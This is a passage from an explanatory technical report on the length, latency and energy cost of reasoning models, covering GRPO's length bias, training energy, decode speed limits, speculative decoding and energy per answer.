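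Some of the growth may come from the way the usual version of GRPO averages the update over the tokens of each answer, which divides the advantage by the answer's length. If two wrong answers to the apple question both have an advantage of −0.58, each token receives a penalty of about 0.0012 in a 500-token answer but only 0.00012 in a 5,000-token answer. Training therefore discourages long wrong answers less than short ones. Among correct answers, it gives the short ones more encouragement.

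Liu and colleagues call this a length bias. Their corrected version, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), divides by a constant instead of the answer's length. It also no longer divides by the standard deviation, which had given extra weight to questions that the model almost always or almost never gets right.

A small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, was trained on MATH problems once with GRPO and once with Dr. GRPO. In both runs, answers got longer as the reward rose. With GRPO, they kept getting longer even after the reward gains had slowed, while Dr. GRPO limited this growth. On separate test problems, the model trained with Dr. GRPO also wrote much shorter wrong answers, without a loss of accuracy.

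This is good evidence that the averaging method can add useless length. It is also evidence that some of the growth is real, because answers still lengthened alongside the reward after the correction. We don't know how much of each occurred in R1-Zero, because the experiment used a model more than 400 times smaller and changed both divisions at once. The formula printed in *DeepSeek-R1* also does not divide by answer length. Liu and colleagues took that term from the original description of GRPO, so R1-Zero's training code may or may not have used it.

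The lengths of R1-Zero's correct answers do not show whether the bias caused the growth either. The bias alone should have made correct answers shorter, yet they grew as much as the wrong ones. But training that lengthens wrong answers can also lengthen correct ones, because an answer is marked right or wrong only after the model has written it.

*RL in Name Only* (2025) found that, with a similar fine-tuning method, training on both correct and wrong answers produced longer outputs than training on correct answers alone. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) compared training on correct answers with training on wrong ones, then repeated the comparison with the corrected algorithm. The accuracy results followed the same pattern both times, so the bias did not explain them.

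Liu and colleagues found the same problem in PPO code. All five open-source implementations they checked divided by answer length, although PPO's formula does not. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, lists Dr. GRPO among the repairs to GRPO.

DeepSeek suggests that PPO may also hold length down. PPO usually subtracts a penalty at every token for drifting from the reference model, so a longer answer can build up a larger total penalty. GRPO keeps the drift penalty out of the reward, which removes one of the few indirect penalties on long answers.

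### How long answers are now

*OckBench* (Du, Kang and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the length of reasoning models' outputs grows about fivefold per year.

The number of tokens needed to reach a given accuracy can nevertheless fall quickly. gu-log's *AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year* (2026), a blog post that summarises Epoch AI's data, gives an example from a set of university-level mathematics problems. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini used 43 million output tokens at high effort and got about 27% right. In December 2025, GPT-5.2 reached the same accuracy at low effort with 5 million. A model that needs fewer tokens to match an earlier model's accuracy may still write more when its user wants higher accuracy.

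Models also differ greatly in how many tokens they use. For *Measuring Thinking Efficiency in Reasoning Models*, published in mid-2025, the AI company Nous Research compared open models, whose weights can be downloaded, with closed models, which are available only through their developers' services. It counted billed output tokens because most closed models hide their reasoning. Open models generally used 1.5 to 4 times as many tokens as closed ones, and up to 10 times as many on simple questions such as what the capital of Australia is.

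Asked which continent Brazil is on, DeepSeek-R1-0528 used reasoning tokens to double-check its answer, discuss whether the question was for a school assignment and weigh mentioning the southern hemisphere. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b restated the question and answered it. On a contest problem about apple trees, both models reached the correct answer, but DeepSeek-R1-0528 averaged 3,104 reasoning tokens and gpt-oss-120b only 268. The reasoning from gpt-oss-120b had clipped phrases, little formatting and fewer repeated checks.

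The gap seems to come from how developers train their models and not from openness, because gpt-oss-120b is an open model. Nous Research also found that closed models had become more concise from version to version, while DeepSeek's and Qwen's models had become wordier. The sample was small, with five knowledge questions, six mathematics problems and a few logic puzzles.

OckBench has since tested newer models on 200 problems in mathematics, programming and science. Four of them had nearly the same accuracy:

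| Model and effort setting | Accuracy | Average output tokens | Output price for all 200 problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, medium | 82.0% | 3,177 | $9.50 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 83.0% | 7,481 | $37.40 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.5% | 28,582 | $142.90 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, max | 82.5% | 83,585 | $4.70 |

DeepSeek-V4-Flash generated 26 times as many tokens as GPT-5.4 and was still the cheapest, because its price per token is low. Token counts are a reliable guide to cost only within one model, or between models with similar costs per token. They are a better guide to delay, because every token adds another sequential step.

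The 26-fold gap is also larger than a user would normally see. Du and colleagues chose problems on which the models' outputs differed most in length. They ran DeepSeek-V4-Flash at maximum effort and GPT-5.4 at medium, and a lower setting might have reduced DeepSeek's accuracy only slightly. OpenAI and Anthropic have both released newer models since the test.

Small models can produce the longest outputs. Qwen3.5-9B averaged 116,200 tokens per problem and solved 21.5%, while the largest model in the same family averaged 26,200 and solved 67.5%. The large model has 397 billion weights but uses only 17 billion of them for each token. Multiplying the weights used per token by the number of tokens gives a rough measure of arithmetic, and by this measure the small model did more than twice as much per problem. Some of its output may have been repetition, because the test always selected the most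 probable next token, which can make a model repeat itself indefinitely.

Length also depends on the problem, though not consistently. GPT-5.2 wrote more as problems got harder, while Gemini 3 Pro wrote around 20,000 tokens on almost every problem, regardless of difficulty. OpenAI's models often wrote long answers even to problems they rarely solved, so a user could wait a long time for a wrong answer. DeepSeek acknowledges that R1 sometimes reasons too much about simple questions.

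### The energy used in training

Writing rollouts is inference, and it uses most of the energy in this kind of training. Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, measured the energy use of Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. The models have 7 billion or 32 billion weights, and each size comes in an Instruct version for ordinary answers and a Think version for long reasoning.

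The Think and Instruct models start from the same 32-billion-weight base model, which has already been trained on some examples of reasoning. Training the Think model from there used 98,464 kilowatt-hours (kWh), about 17 times the 5,659 kWh used for the Instruct model. Morrison and colleagues measured the GPUs' power use and multiplied it by 2.088 to include the data centre's other equipment and cooling.

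Generating rollouts used 87% of the Think model's energy, as they averaged over 10,000 tokens and could be as long as 32,768. The part of the system that updates the weights processed about 18.7 billion tokens. This was 33 times as many as for the Instruct model, because the Think model's answers were longer and its training had more steps.

The Olmo team generated answers on one group of GPUs and updated the weights on another. The generating GPUs drew about 600 watts each, close to their maximum. The updating GPUs averaged 130 to 220 watts because they were idle about 75% of the time, waiting for answers. The longest answers caused much of the delay, and adding generating GPUs did not fully solve the problem. The delay would have been worse without continuous batching, which, by the team's estimate, avoided wasting 54% of the computation.

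The energy did produce better performance. Compared with the preceding stage of training, reinforcement learning added 5 to 6 percentage points on tests of complex reasoning and 8 to 13 on tests of following instructions.

The final reasoning run used little energy compared with the rest of the Olmo 3 project. Training the shared 32-billion-weight base model took about 1.51 million kWh, and the Think model's additional training added 6.5% to that. Experiments, failed runs and other development work accounted for 82.2% of all GPU hours, excluding those spent generating training data. Including data generation, the whole project used about 12.3 million kWh.

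### Spreading the training cost over later answers

Training happens once, but people can use the finished model many times. A full account of the energy per answer is therefore

energy per answer = energy to generate the answer + training energy / number of answers over the model's lifetime.

The second term depends on how much of the training one counts. The table divides three training totals for Olmo 3 by different numbers of answers. The middle column adds the shared base model's training to the Think model's own. The last column covers the training of all four models, so the number of answers on the left includes answers from any of them.

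| Answers over the model's lifetime | Think training only (98,464 kWh) | Base model and Think training (1.61 million kWh) | Whole project (12.3 million kWh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 98 Wh | 1,613 Wh | 12,300 Wh |
| 100 million | 0.98 Wh | 16 Wh | 123 Wh |
| 10 billion | 0.01 Wh | 0.16 Wh | 1.2 Wh |
| 1 trillion | 0.0001 Wh | 0.002 Wh | 0.01 Wh |

The reasoned answer in the invented example at the start used 0.56 Wh. At that rate, generating answers would use as much energy as the Think training after about 176 million answers, and as much as the whole project after about 22 billion. A service with 71.4 million requests a day, the lower of the two volumes that Kim and colleagues considered, would reach these totals in two and a half days and about ten months, respectively.

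When answers are longer, fewer of them are needed to match the energy used in training. At the same invented figure of 1 J per output token, an answer of 10,000 tokens uses about 2.8 Wh, and 35 million such answers would match the Think training. Most of the energy for a heavily used reasoning model therefore goes into answering questions. Training can still use more energy than answering if a research model has few users or its developer replaces it after a few months.

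## How long a decision takes

The rollouts in Olmo 3's reasoning training averaged over 10,000 tokens. A model that writes 100 tokens per second needs more than 100 seconds for a chain of thought of that length, and the user gets no answer until it ends. An agent may need many such chains, with tools running in between.

### The parts of the wait

Before prefill can start, a request has to cross the network and may wait in a queue. The model then writes its reasoning and its answer, and in an agent a tool may have to run before the next step. For steps that run in sequence,

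latency = sum over steps of [delay + prefill time + (reasoning tokens + answer tokens) × time per token + tool time],

where the delay covers the network and the queue. Suppose an agent takes 20 steps. At each step, the delay and prefill take 1 second, the model writes 300 tokens at 100 per second, and a tool runs for 1 second. Each step takes 5 seconds and the whole decision takes 100. Doubling the speed of decode would cut this to 70 seconds, while halving the number of steps would cut it to 50.

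Yang and Zhu (2026), in *Toward Reliable Design of LLM-Enabled Agentic Workflows*, give rules for calculating how long combined steps take. A loop of K rounds takes K times as long as one round. Parallel calls take as long as the slowest one, so the average wait is longer than the average call. If two calls each independently take either 2 or 10 seconds with equal probability, each averages 6 seconds, but the wait for both averages 8, because at least one is slow three times out of four.

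Ghoshal and Al-Bustami (2026), in *When Do Tools and Planning Help Large Language Models Think?*, timed GPT-4o, a 2024 model, answering questions about historical events, both in a single call and as an agent that planned, queried a database and revised its plan. The single call took about 8 seconds and was 47.5% accurate. The agent took about 317 seconds, roughly 40 times as long, and was 67.5% accurate. There were only 40 questions, so the agent got eight more right. When the task was to write a persuasive reply to a forum post, planning and web search also added a lot of time but didn't consistently improve the results.

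*Time to first token* is the wait until the first token of any kind arrives, and *time to first answer token* is the wait until the answer itself begins. Artificial Analysis, an independent firm that tests commercial services, defines both in its *Language Model API Performance Benchmarking Methodology*. The two times are the same when the model answers directly, without reasoning first. If the delay and prefill take 1 second and the model then writes 2,000 reasoning tokens at 100 per second, the first token arrives after 1 second but the answer begins after 21.

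A short time to first token can precede a long wait. The blogger Ganglani (2026) measured 290 milliseconds for Google's Gemini 4 Argon in *Streaming TTFT Benchmark*. At 100 tokens per second, the model could generate at most 29 tokens in that time, so the figure can't include a long chain of thought.

The formula matches measurements well for a direct answer. Artificial Analysis timed Claude Opus 4.5 without reasoning at 1.34 seconds to the first token and 48 tokens per second. For a 500-token answer, the formula gives 1.34 + 500/48 = 11.8 seconds, and the firm lists 11.74 seconds.

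### The memory limit on decode speed

Decode is slow because it has to read the weights and the KV cache from memory for every token, so the speed of the memory sets an upper limit:

tokens per second for one request ≤ memory bandwidth / (bytes of weights + bytes of KV cache).

One example is Qwen3-32B, an open model that Shen, Su and colleagues (2026) ran on an Nvidia H200 GPU in *DynBranch*, a study of agent latency. The model has 32.8 billion weights of two bytes each, or 65.6 gigabytes. Each token in the cache takes up 256 KiB, so a text of 10,000 tokens adds 2.6 gigabytes, for a total of 68.2. The H200 reads 4,800 gigabytes per second, so the limit is 4,800 / 68.2, or about 70 tokens per second. Nvidia's newer B200 reads about 8,000 gigabytes per second, which raises the limit to about 117.

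The H200 does the arithmetic for one token in less than a tenth of a millisecond, but the memory reads take 14 milliseconds. Prefill avoids most of these reads, so the H200 processes a 10,000-token prompt in about a second but needs well over two minutes to generate 10,000 tokens.

Real speeds fall below the limit, since no program uses the full bandwidth all the time. A provider can raise the limit by splitting the model across several GPUs, which read their shares of the weights at the same time. Four H200s have a limit of about 280 tokens per second for this model, before accounting for the time they spend exchanging results. Storing each weight in one byte instead of two nearly doubles the speed, but can make the answers worse.

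Many large models also use only some of their weights for each token. The Qwen model with 397 billion weights that Du and colleagues tested uses 17 billion at a time, so generating one token means reading about half as many weights as in Qwen3-32B. However, storing the whole model at two bytes per weight takes at least six H200s. When many requests run together, their tokens use different parts of the model, so each step reads more of the weights.

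### One long chain or forty short ones

A chain of 10,000 tokens takes 100 seconds at 100 tokens per second. Forty chains of 250 tokens contain the same amount of text but finish in about 2.5 seconds if they run in parallel.

The short chains also need less memory traffic. The long chain takes 10,000 passes over the weights, while the forty short ones share 250. Excluding the prompt, the long chain reads about 50 million cached positions and the short ones about 1.2 million in total, because each short chain reads only its own text. The saving in weight reads is smaller on a busy server, where the long chain shares its passes with other users' requests.

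A long chain of reasoning lets a model do calculations that it can't do in a short one. Each token passes through a fixed number of layers (64 in Qwen3-32B), which limits how many sequential operations the model can do before it outputs the next token. If the model writes down an intermediate result, it can start again at the first layer with that result as input. A chain of 10,000 tokens therefore allows up to 640,000 layer operations in sequence, compared with 16,000 for a chain of 250 tokens.

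Suppose a problem has 20 steps, each of which takes 100 tokens and depends on the result of the previous one. A chain of 250 tokens ends during the third step. Forty such chains all end near the same point, and voting among them can't supply the remaining steps. In a longer chain, the model can also detect an error at token 3,000 and try a different method with the failed attempt still in its context. Parallel chains have separate contexts, so several may repeat the same mistake.

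Short chains are better when a problem needs little sequential work but the model often gets it wrong by chance. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of success, at least one of forty will be right 98.5% of the time. The system still has to identify the correct attempt. A program that checks answers will find it, but a majority vote will fail if a wrong answer is more common than the right one.

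Many procedures combine sequential and parallel calls. For example, the tree search for the Game of 24 makes hundreds of calls, but only six in sequence.

### Concurrency and speed per user

If n requests run together, each decode step reads the weights once and n separate caches. The limit becomes

tokens per second for each request ≤ memory bandwidth / (bytes of weights + n × bytes of KV cache per request).

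For Qwen3-32B on one H200, with 10,000 tokens in each cache, this gives:

| Requests at once | Tokens per second for each | Tokens per second in total | Time to write 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 70 | 14 s |
| 8 | 55 | 443 | 18 s |
| 24 | 37 | 897 | 27 s |

With 24 requests at once, the GPU produces almost 13 times as much text as with one, and each user waits about twice as long. Memory runs out at about 28 requests of this length. With caches of only 500 tokens, each of 24 requests would run nearly as fast as a single request alone.

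Shen and colleagues measured how much a request of fixed size slows down when the server handles other requests at the same time. One to three extra requests raised the median latency by 4% to 6%, and 48 raised it by 53%. They then kept the number of extra requests at 24 and varied their length. Latency rose by 11% when each contained almost no text and by 145% when each contained 4,500 words. The larger increase is more than the additional cache reads alone would cause, probably because the server also had to run prefill for the long texts.

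Some providers sell extra speed. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Fast mode generates tokens up to 2.5 times as fast at double the price per token. Running fewer requests per machine can speed up decode, but it may not be enough. In the Qwen example, going from 24 requests to one less than doubles the remaining user's speed and cuts the machine's total output by over 90%. If Anthropic's servers behave similarly, the fact that Fast mode costs only twice as much suggests that it also uses other methods.

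### Speculative decoding

*Speculative decoding* lets a model produce several tokens in one pass over its weights. A small, fast draft model proposes the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all together, much as it reads a prompt. In the apple problem, after the large model has written "23 −", the draft model might propose "20 = 3". If the large model accepts all of these tokens, one pass replaces several. If it rejects one, the program keeps the tokens before it and uses the large model's own choice in its place.

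The check can preserve the quality of the output by giving each possible text exactly the same probability as if the large model had written it alone. Suppose the draft model gave its token a probability of q and the large model gives it p. The program accepts the token if p is at least q, and otherwise accepts it with probability p/q. After a rejection, it picks a replacement from the tokens to which the draft model gave a lower probability than the large model did, in proportion to the difference.

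If the draft model proposes k tokens and each has an independent probability a of acceptance, the average number of tokens per pass is

(1 − a^(k+1)) / (1 − a).

With four proposed tokens and 80% acceptance, each pass of the large model yields 3.4 tokens on average. If drafting one token takes 5% as long as a pass of the large model, the round takes 1.2 times as long as an ordinary step, so generation is about 2.8 times as fast. At 50% acceptance, it is only 1.6 times as fast. Speed therefore depends on how predictable the text is, which is partly why Artificial Analysis uses varied prompts in its speed tests.

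Speculative decoding uses arithmetic capacity that would otherwise sit idle during memory reads, so it speeds up a busy server less. *EAGLE-3* (2025), in which a small network drafts tokens from the large model's internal values, made generation up to 6.5 times as fast. On a server processing 64 requests at a time, it raised total throughput by 38%.

The method generates each reasoning token faster but does not shorten the chain. A threefold speed-up reduces the 100-second chain to 33 seconds, which is still 13 times as long as the forty short chains took without the method.

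### Starting an agent's next step early

The same idea works for whole steps of an agent. While the model is still writing out which tool it wants, the system can guess the choice and start running the tool. If the guess is right, the result is ready sooner. If it is wrong, the system discards the work and continues as usual. The average time saved at one step is at most

probability of a correct guess × the shorter of (time to make the choice, time to run the next step).

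If the model needs 4 seconds to choose a tool and the tool takes 3 seconds to run, guessing the tool and running it while the model is still choosing saves at most 1.5 seconds on average when half the guesses are right.

Shen and colleagues built DynBranch, a system that predicts next steps, runs them early, and reuses results from earlier requests. They tested it with Qwen3-32B on four kinds of work: choosing functions to call, answering multi-step questions with ReAct, handing research topics to subagents, and offering a user a menu of actions. Early execution alone reduced average latency by 8.5% to 34.4% on the first three, where the model makes the choice. With the menu, it cut the wait after the user's choice by about 47%, because the system could prepare the likely actions while the user was deciding. Early execution and reuse together cut latency by 46% to 66%.

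In one request, the model had to compute an area and convert the result to other units. Without DynBranch, four steps that depended on the model's choices took 6.5 seconds in total. DynBranch ran them while the model was still making those choices, and the request finished 5.75 seconds sooner.

Starting work on guessed choices uses hardware that other requests may need. On the function-calling task, preparing up to three candidates at each choice lowered average latency from 18.2 to 15.2 seconds but added 19.8 seconds of GPU work per request, a third of which the system discarded. Open-ended choices, such as ReAct's search terms, are harder to predict, and the top three guesses included the next term 61% of the time. Compared with reuse alone, adding early execution shortened these requests by 16.0% on a lightly loaded server but by only 0.4% on a busy one.

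A system can safely run a guessed step in advance only if the step does no harm when it turns out to be unnecessary, such as a search or a calculation. It can't make a payment in advance and then discard the result. The latency figures come from tests in which DynBranch had a fixed template for each kind of work, which marked where choices would occur. An agent without such a template would be harder to speed up this way.

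### Response times in late 2026

Reasoning adds far more to current response times than prefill or the network does. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard* listed a time to first answer token of 1.23 seconds for the version of Qwen3 Omni 30B without reasoning and 24.72 seconds for the version with it. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Instant took 1.72 seconds.

The most capable models take much longer to start answering at their highest effort settings. Claude Fable 5.2 took 231.55 seconds, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. At its measured speed of 103 tokens per second, it could generate roughly 24,000 tokens in that time. A later measurement in November gave 200 seconds for the same model, 148 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 140 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open model.

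Lower settings shorten the wait to a few seconds. The table gives the time to first answer token for two slightly older models, from Artificial Analysis' pages on GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.

| Effort setting | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 3.07 s | 2.76 s |
| Medium | 5.91 s | 5.64 s |
| High | 36.70 s | 9.33 s |
| Extra high | 96.50 s | 14.09 s |
| Maximum | 200.35 s | 22.92 s |

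GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 take about the same time at low and medium effort. At maximum effort, GPT-6 Astra takes almost nine times as long, so users who switch models can't rely on the name of a setting to predict the wait.

Reasoned answers already took longer than direct ones in 2025. A slide at that year's AI Engineer World's Fair listed a median of 4.7 seconds for a complete response from GPT-4.1 and over 40 seconds for o4-mini at high effort.

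A model that starts answering sooner can still take longer to finish a task. Artificial Analysis also estimates the time per task in its Intelligence Index, a set of tests that includes multi-step programming, research and office work. At maximum effort, Claude Opus 5 started its answers much sooner than GPT-6 Astra but needed 25.5 minutes per task, compared with 19.2 for GPT-6 Astra. Claude Fable 5.2 needed 44.1 minutes, compared with a median of 12.9 for similar models. At the other extreme, GPT-6 Luna at low effort needed 0.6 minutes, according to Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of Models*.

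Artificial Analysis calculates these times by dividing the number of output tokens by the output speed, according to its *Benchmarking Methodology*. Fable's 44.1 minutes therefore correspond to about 270,000 output tokens per task. The calculation leaves out the time tools take, so a user would wait longer than these figures show.

### The slowest requests

Artificial Analysis publishes response times as averages of medians. A median is the time within which half of all requests finish, so it doesn't show how slow the rest are. Engineers therefore also report the 95th and 99th percentiles (p95 and p99), the times within which 95% and 99% of requests finish.

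Suppose one service answers every request in 5 seconds, and a second answers 95% of requests in 5 seconds and the remaining 5% in 60. Both have a median latency of 5 seconds. An agent that makes 20 calls in sequence finishes in 100 seconds with the first service. With the second, it has a 64% chance of at least one slow call and takes 155 seconds on average.

If a system draws 40 samples in parallel and waits for all of them, at least one will be slow 87% of the time, and the decision will then take 60 seconds instead of 5. The system could instead count the votes once 35 samples have arrived, but slower samples may tend to give different answers, so leaving them out could change the result.

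Reasoning makes slow requests more likely because the model determines the length of its chain of thought as it writes. One question can lead to 500 reasoning tokens and another of the same length to 50,000. The number of steps an agent takes also varies, as Kim and colleagues found with ReAct.

Methods that lower average latency don't always lower p99 latency. On the three kinds of work in which the model makes the choices, DynBranch lowered p99 latency by 11% to 36% compared with the same server without reuse or early execution. On the menu task, Shen and colleagues found no improvement in p99, although DynBranch had cut the average sharply.

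A cap on output tokens limits how long a decision can take. Artificial Analysis allows models that often reason at length up to 128,000 output tokens per response, which would take 21 minutes to generate at 100 tokens per second. A lower cap shortens that maximum, but a model that reaches the cap while still reasoning returns no answer.

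## Energy per token and per answer

A server draws power for as long as it works on a request, but many requests can share that power. Each decode step produces one token for every request in progress, so

energy per output token = power × time per step / number of requests in progress.

If a GPU draws 700 watts and a step takes 14 milliseconds, the step uses about 10 J. A user alone on the machine accounts for all of it. With 24 users the step takes nearly twice as long, but each user accounts for only 0.8 J.

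### Memory traffic and concurrency

The GPU spends most of a decode step reading from memory. Fortuna, Hanžel and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should Agents Live?*, a study of agents in telecommunication networks, therefore calculate the energy from the amount of data it reads:

energy per output token ≈ (power / memory bandwidth) × (bytes of weights / requests + bytes of KV cache per request).

The first factor, energy per byte, is 0.146 J per gigabyte for an H200 that draws its maximum of 700 watts and reads 4,800 gigabytes per second. Qwen3-32B, the model in the earlier speed calculations, has 65.6 gigabytes of weights, and a text of 10,000 tokens adds 2.6 gigabytes of cache. For a single request, reading the weights takes 9.6 J per token and reading the cache takes 0.4 J. When 24 requests share each read of the weights, that energy falls to 0.4 J per token, but reading each request's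 cache still takes 0.4 J.

Input tokens take much less energy than output tokens. An H200 processes a 10,000-token prompt in about a second, which is 0.07 J per token at 700 watts. This hardly depends on concurrency, because prefill already keeps the arithmetic units busy. With 24 requests in progress, an output token takes about 11 times as much energy as an input token, so prefill uses more energy than decode only if the prompt is more than 11 times as long as the output. That is rare in a chat but common in an agent that reprocesses a long history without a cache.

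All these values are upper limits, because a GPU waiting for memory seldom draws its rated power. Fortuna and colleagues report that, in the ML.ENERGY benchmark, calculations from rated power overstated the measured energy by up to 4.1 times.

### Why late tokens use more energy

As a chain of thought grows, its cache takes up more memory and fewer requests fit on the GPU. Each step then produces fewer tokens for about the same energy. An H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, which leaves about 75 for caches when it runs Qwen3-32B. If the server always takes as many requests as will fit, the formula gives:

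| Text in each request | Requests that fit | Energy per output token |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 tokens | 143 | 0.14 J |
| 10,000 tokens | 28 | 0.72 J |
| 30,000 tokens | 9 | 2.2 J |

A token near the end of a 30,000-token chain takes about 15 times as much energy as one near the 2,000th position. The table assumes all requests on the server are equally long. On a real server, short and long requests run together, so a long chain also raises the energy per token for other users by taking up space their requests could have used.

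The effect is small when the GPU runs only one request. A single chain of 30,000 tokens adds only 7.9 gigabytes to the 65.6 that the GPU already reads for each token, so the energy per token rises by about 12% from the first token to the last. In tests that run one request at a time, every token will therefore take nearly the same energy.

### Active weights

*Mixture-of-experts* models use only some of their weights for each token, so their energy use per token depends more on the number of active weights than on the total number. Fortuna and colleagues cite measurements in which a model with 3 billion active weights out of 30 billion used 3.56 times less energy per token than an ordinary model with 32 billion. The saving is smaller than the tenfold difference in active weights, probably because simultaneous requests use different parts of the model and the hardware still has to read the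 caches. They also cite measurements in which a Llama 3 model with 70 billion weights used 18 times as much energy per token as one with 1 billion.

### Measurements on busy servers

ML.ENERGY measures the GPU energy of open models while a server handles many requests. University of Michigan's *AI energy use* (2026) introduces the project's software and public leaderboard. ML.ENERGY's *Release* (2026) describes version 3.0, which added reasoning tasks and Nvidia's B200 GPU.

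Fortuna and colleagues report that raising the number of simultaneous requests from 4 to 64 on an H100, an older Nvidia GPU, cut the energy per answer about 3.5-fold. If all the energy went into reading the weights, which the requests share, the reduction would have been 16-fold. It was smaller because each request also uses energy for its own work, such as reading its cache and doing its arithmetic.

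Version 3.0 gives a median of 0.04 Wh per answer for Llama 3.1 with 70 billion weights and 0.21 Wh with 405 billion. Both models generated about 360 tokens per answer on average, so each token took roughly 0.4 J in the smaller model and 2 J in the larger. The invented figure of 1 J per output token in the opening example lies between these values.

On reasoning tasks, DeepSeek-R1 generated an average of 11,287 tokens per answer and used a median of 7.45 Wh on B200s. DeepSeek-V3, which has the same architecture, generated 8,968 tokens and used 3.32 Wh. R1's answers were 26% longer but took more than twice the energy, because each token took about 2.4 J, compared with 1.3 J for V3. Lower concurrency with longer texts could explain part of this gap, as could differences in the server's settings.

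### Reasoning on and off in the same model

In *Where Does the Energy Go?*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether reasoning tokens take more energy than ordinary ones. They ran Qwen3.8-27B on 90 AIME problems and the 500 problems of MATH-500, once with reasoning on and once with it off. They used a server with two Nvidia RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell GPUs and measured the energy used by the whole server, including processors, memory and fans.

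| Problems and mode | Output tokens per problem | Energy per token | Energy per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME, reasoning off | 5,991 | 29.75 J | 49.5 Wh |
| AIME, reasoning on | 10,506 | 29.80 J | 87.0 Wh |
| MATH-500, reasoning off | 1,488 | 29.68 J | 12.3 Wh |
| MATH-500, reasoning on | 1,800 | 29.76 J | 14.9 Wh |

Turning reasoning on changed the energy per token by less than 0.4%. The energy per problem rose by 75% on AIME and 21% on MATH-500, almost exactly as much as the number of tokens did. These increases are modest because the model wrote out long solutions even with reasoning off. The increase would be much larger for a model that replies with a single number when reasoning is off.

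The 87 Wh (313 kilojoules) used for an AIME problem would run a ten-watt LED lamp for almost nine hours. The figure is so high because the server handled one problem at a time, so no other request shared the power. At about 48 tokens per second, a solution of 10,506 tokens took 219 seconds, during which the server drew about 1,430 watts.

Luo and colleagues also tested the same server and model with chat prompts arriving at different rates:

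| New requests per second | Server power | Tokens per second in total | Energy per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,185 W | 401 | 2.96 J |
| 4 | 1,327 W | 1,158 | 1.15 J |
| 16 | 1,375 W | 1,494 | 0.92 J |

Power rose by only 16% while output nearly quadrupled. At 0.92 J per token, the AIME solution would take 2.7 Wh instead of 87 Wh. A server handling only AIME problems would use more energy per token, because their long caches would leave room for fewer requests than short chats do. The server was also saturated at this rate. Doubling new requests from 8 to 16 per second raised output by only 3%, so many users would have had to wait.

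The throughput figures may be slightly too favourable. Luo and colleagues write that about 20 requests ran in parallel at the higher loads. At 48 tokens per second each, 20 requests would produce 960 tokens per second, not 1,494. Either more requests ran in parallel, or the total includes some prompt tokens.

A test with power limits confirmed that memory is the bottleneck for a single chain of reasoning. Each GPU normally drew about 420 watts, and a limit of 400 watts did not slow it down. A limit of 300 watts forced the GPUs to lower their clock speed so much that output fell to about a third. Energy per token rose to 2.5 times its value at 400 watts because the rest of the server kept drawing power while each token took longer to generate.

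A software-repair agent running on this server used even more energy per output token, 58.4 J. While a tool ran, the model produced no tokens, but the processors stayed active and the GPUs still drew power, though their combined draw fell from about 800 watts to 150. The model also had to reread a history that grew with every turn. Each task took an average of 2,989 kilojoules, or 830 Wh.

### Google's and OpenAI's figures for a user query

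In August 2025, Google reported that the median text prompt in its Gemini app used 0.24 Wh, based on measurements across its working servers. According to Mytton's *Energy use of AI inference*, the AI chips used 58% of this energy, or about 0.14 Wh. The rest went to processors and memory, machines held in reserve, and data-centre overhead such as cooling.

To get its median of 0.24 Wh per prompt, Google calculated the average energy per prompt for each of its models, ranked the models by that average, and took the value for the model that served the middle prompt in the ranking. This differs from the median of individual prompts' energy use. A prompt that sets off a long chain of thought may therefore use many times 0.24 Wh without changing Google's figure.

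Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in a 2025 blog post that the average ChatGPT query uses 0.34 Wh. He did not say whether OpenAI had measured or estimated this figure, what it included, or how long the answers were. Long reasoning should raise an average more than a median, but how much depends on the share of queries that used reasoning at the time.

Epoch AI's *How much energy does ChatGPT use?* gives an outside estimate close to both, about 0.3 Wh for a 500-token GPT-4o answer. It calculated this from the arithmetic the answer requires, assuming that the chips run at 10% of their maximum speed. GPT-4o answered without a chain of thought, so the estimate applies only to direct answers.

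### A model of short and long queries

In *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling*, Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues (2025) estimated how the energy used by a query changes with the length of its output. All of them work for Microsoft, which runs large data centres for AI. For models with over 200 billion weights, the version published in the journal *Joule* in 2026 gives a median of 0.31 Wh per query when the median output is 300 tokens, and 3.91 Wh when it is 5,000 tokens. The preprint gave slightly higher values, 0.34 and 4.32 Wh.

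Their formula multiplies the energy per token by the number of tokens:

energy in Wh = PUE × server power in kilowatts × output tokens / (3.6 × tokens per second).

*PUE*, or power usage effectiveness, is the total energy a data centre uses divided by the energy its computers use. A PUE of 1.2 means cooling and power distribution add 20% to the computers' energy use. Dividing by 3.6 converts kilojoules to watt-hours.

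The inputs vary from query to query, so Oviedo and colleagues drew 10,000 random combinations of them:

- **Server power:** A server with eight H100s draws at most 10.2 kilowatts. The model centres on 70% of the maximum, with most values between 40% and 90%.
- **PUE:** Most values lie between 1.05 and 1.40.
- **Output length:** Lengths follow an exponential distribution, in which most answers are short and a few are very long. The prompt always has 500 tokens.
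- **Tokens per second:** These come from published speed tests of servers running at full load.

DeepSeek-R1 needs ten H100s in this model, with a maximum of 12.5 kilowatts. At 70% of that, a PUE of 1.2 and the highest measured speed of 1,300 tokens per second, an answer of 5,000 tokens takes

1.2 × 8.75 × 5,000 / (3.6 × 1,300) = 11.2 Wh,

close to the median of 10.6 Wh that Oviedo and colleagues report for this model. The 3.91 Wh is lower because it pools R1 with two models that run faster, Llama 3.1 405B and Nvidia's Llama 3.1 Nemotron Ultra 253B.

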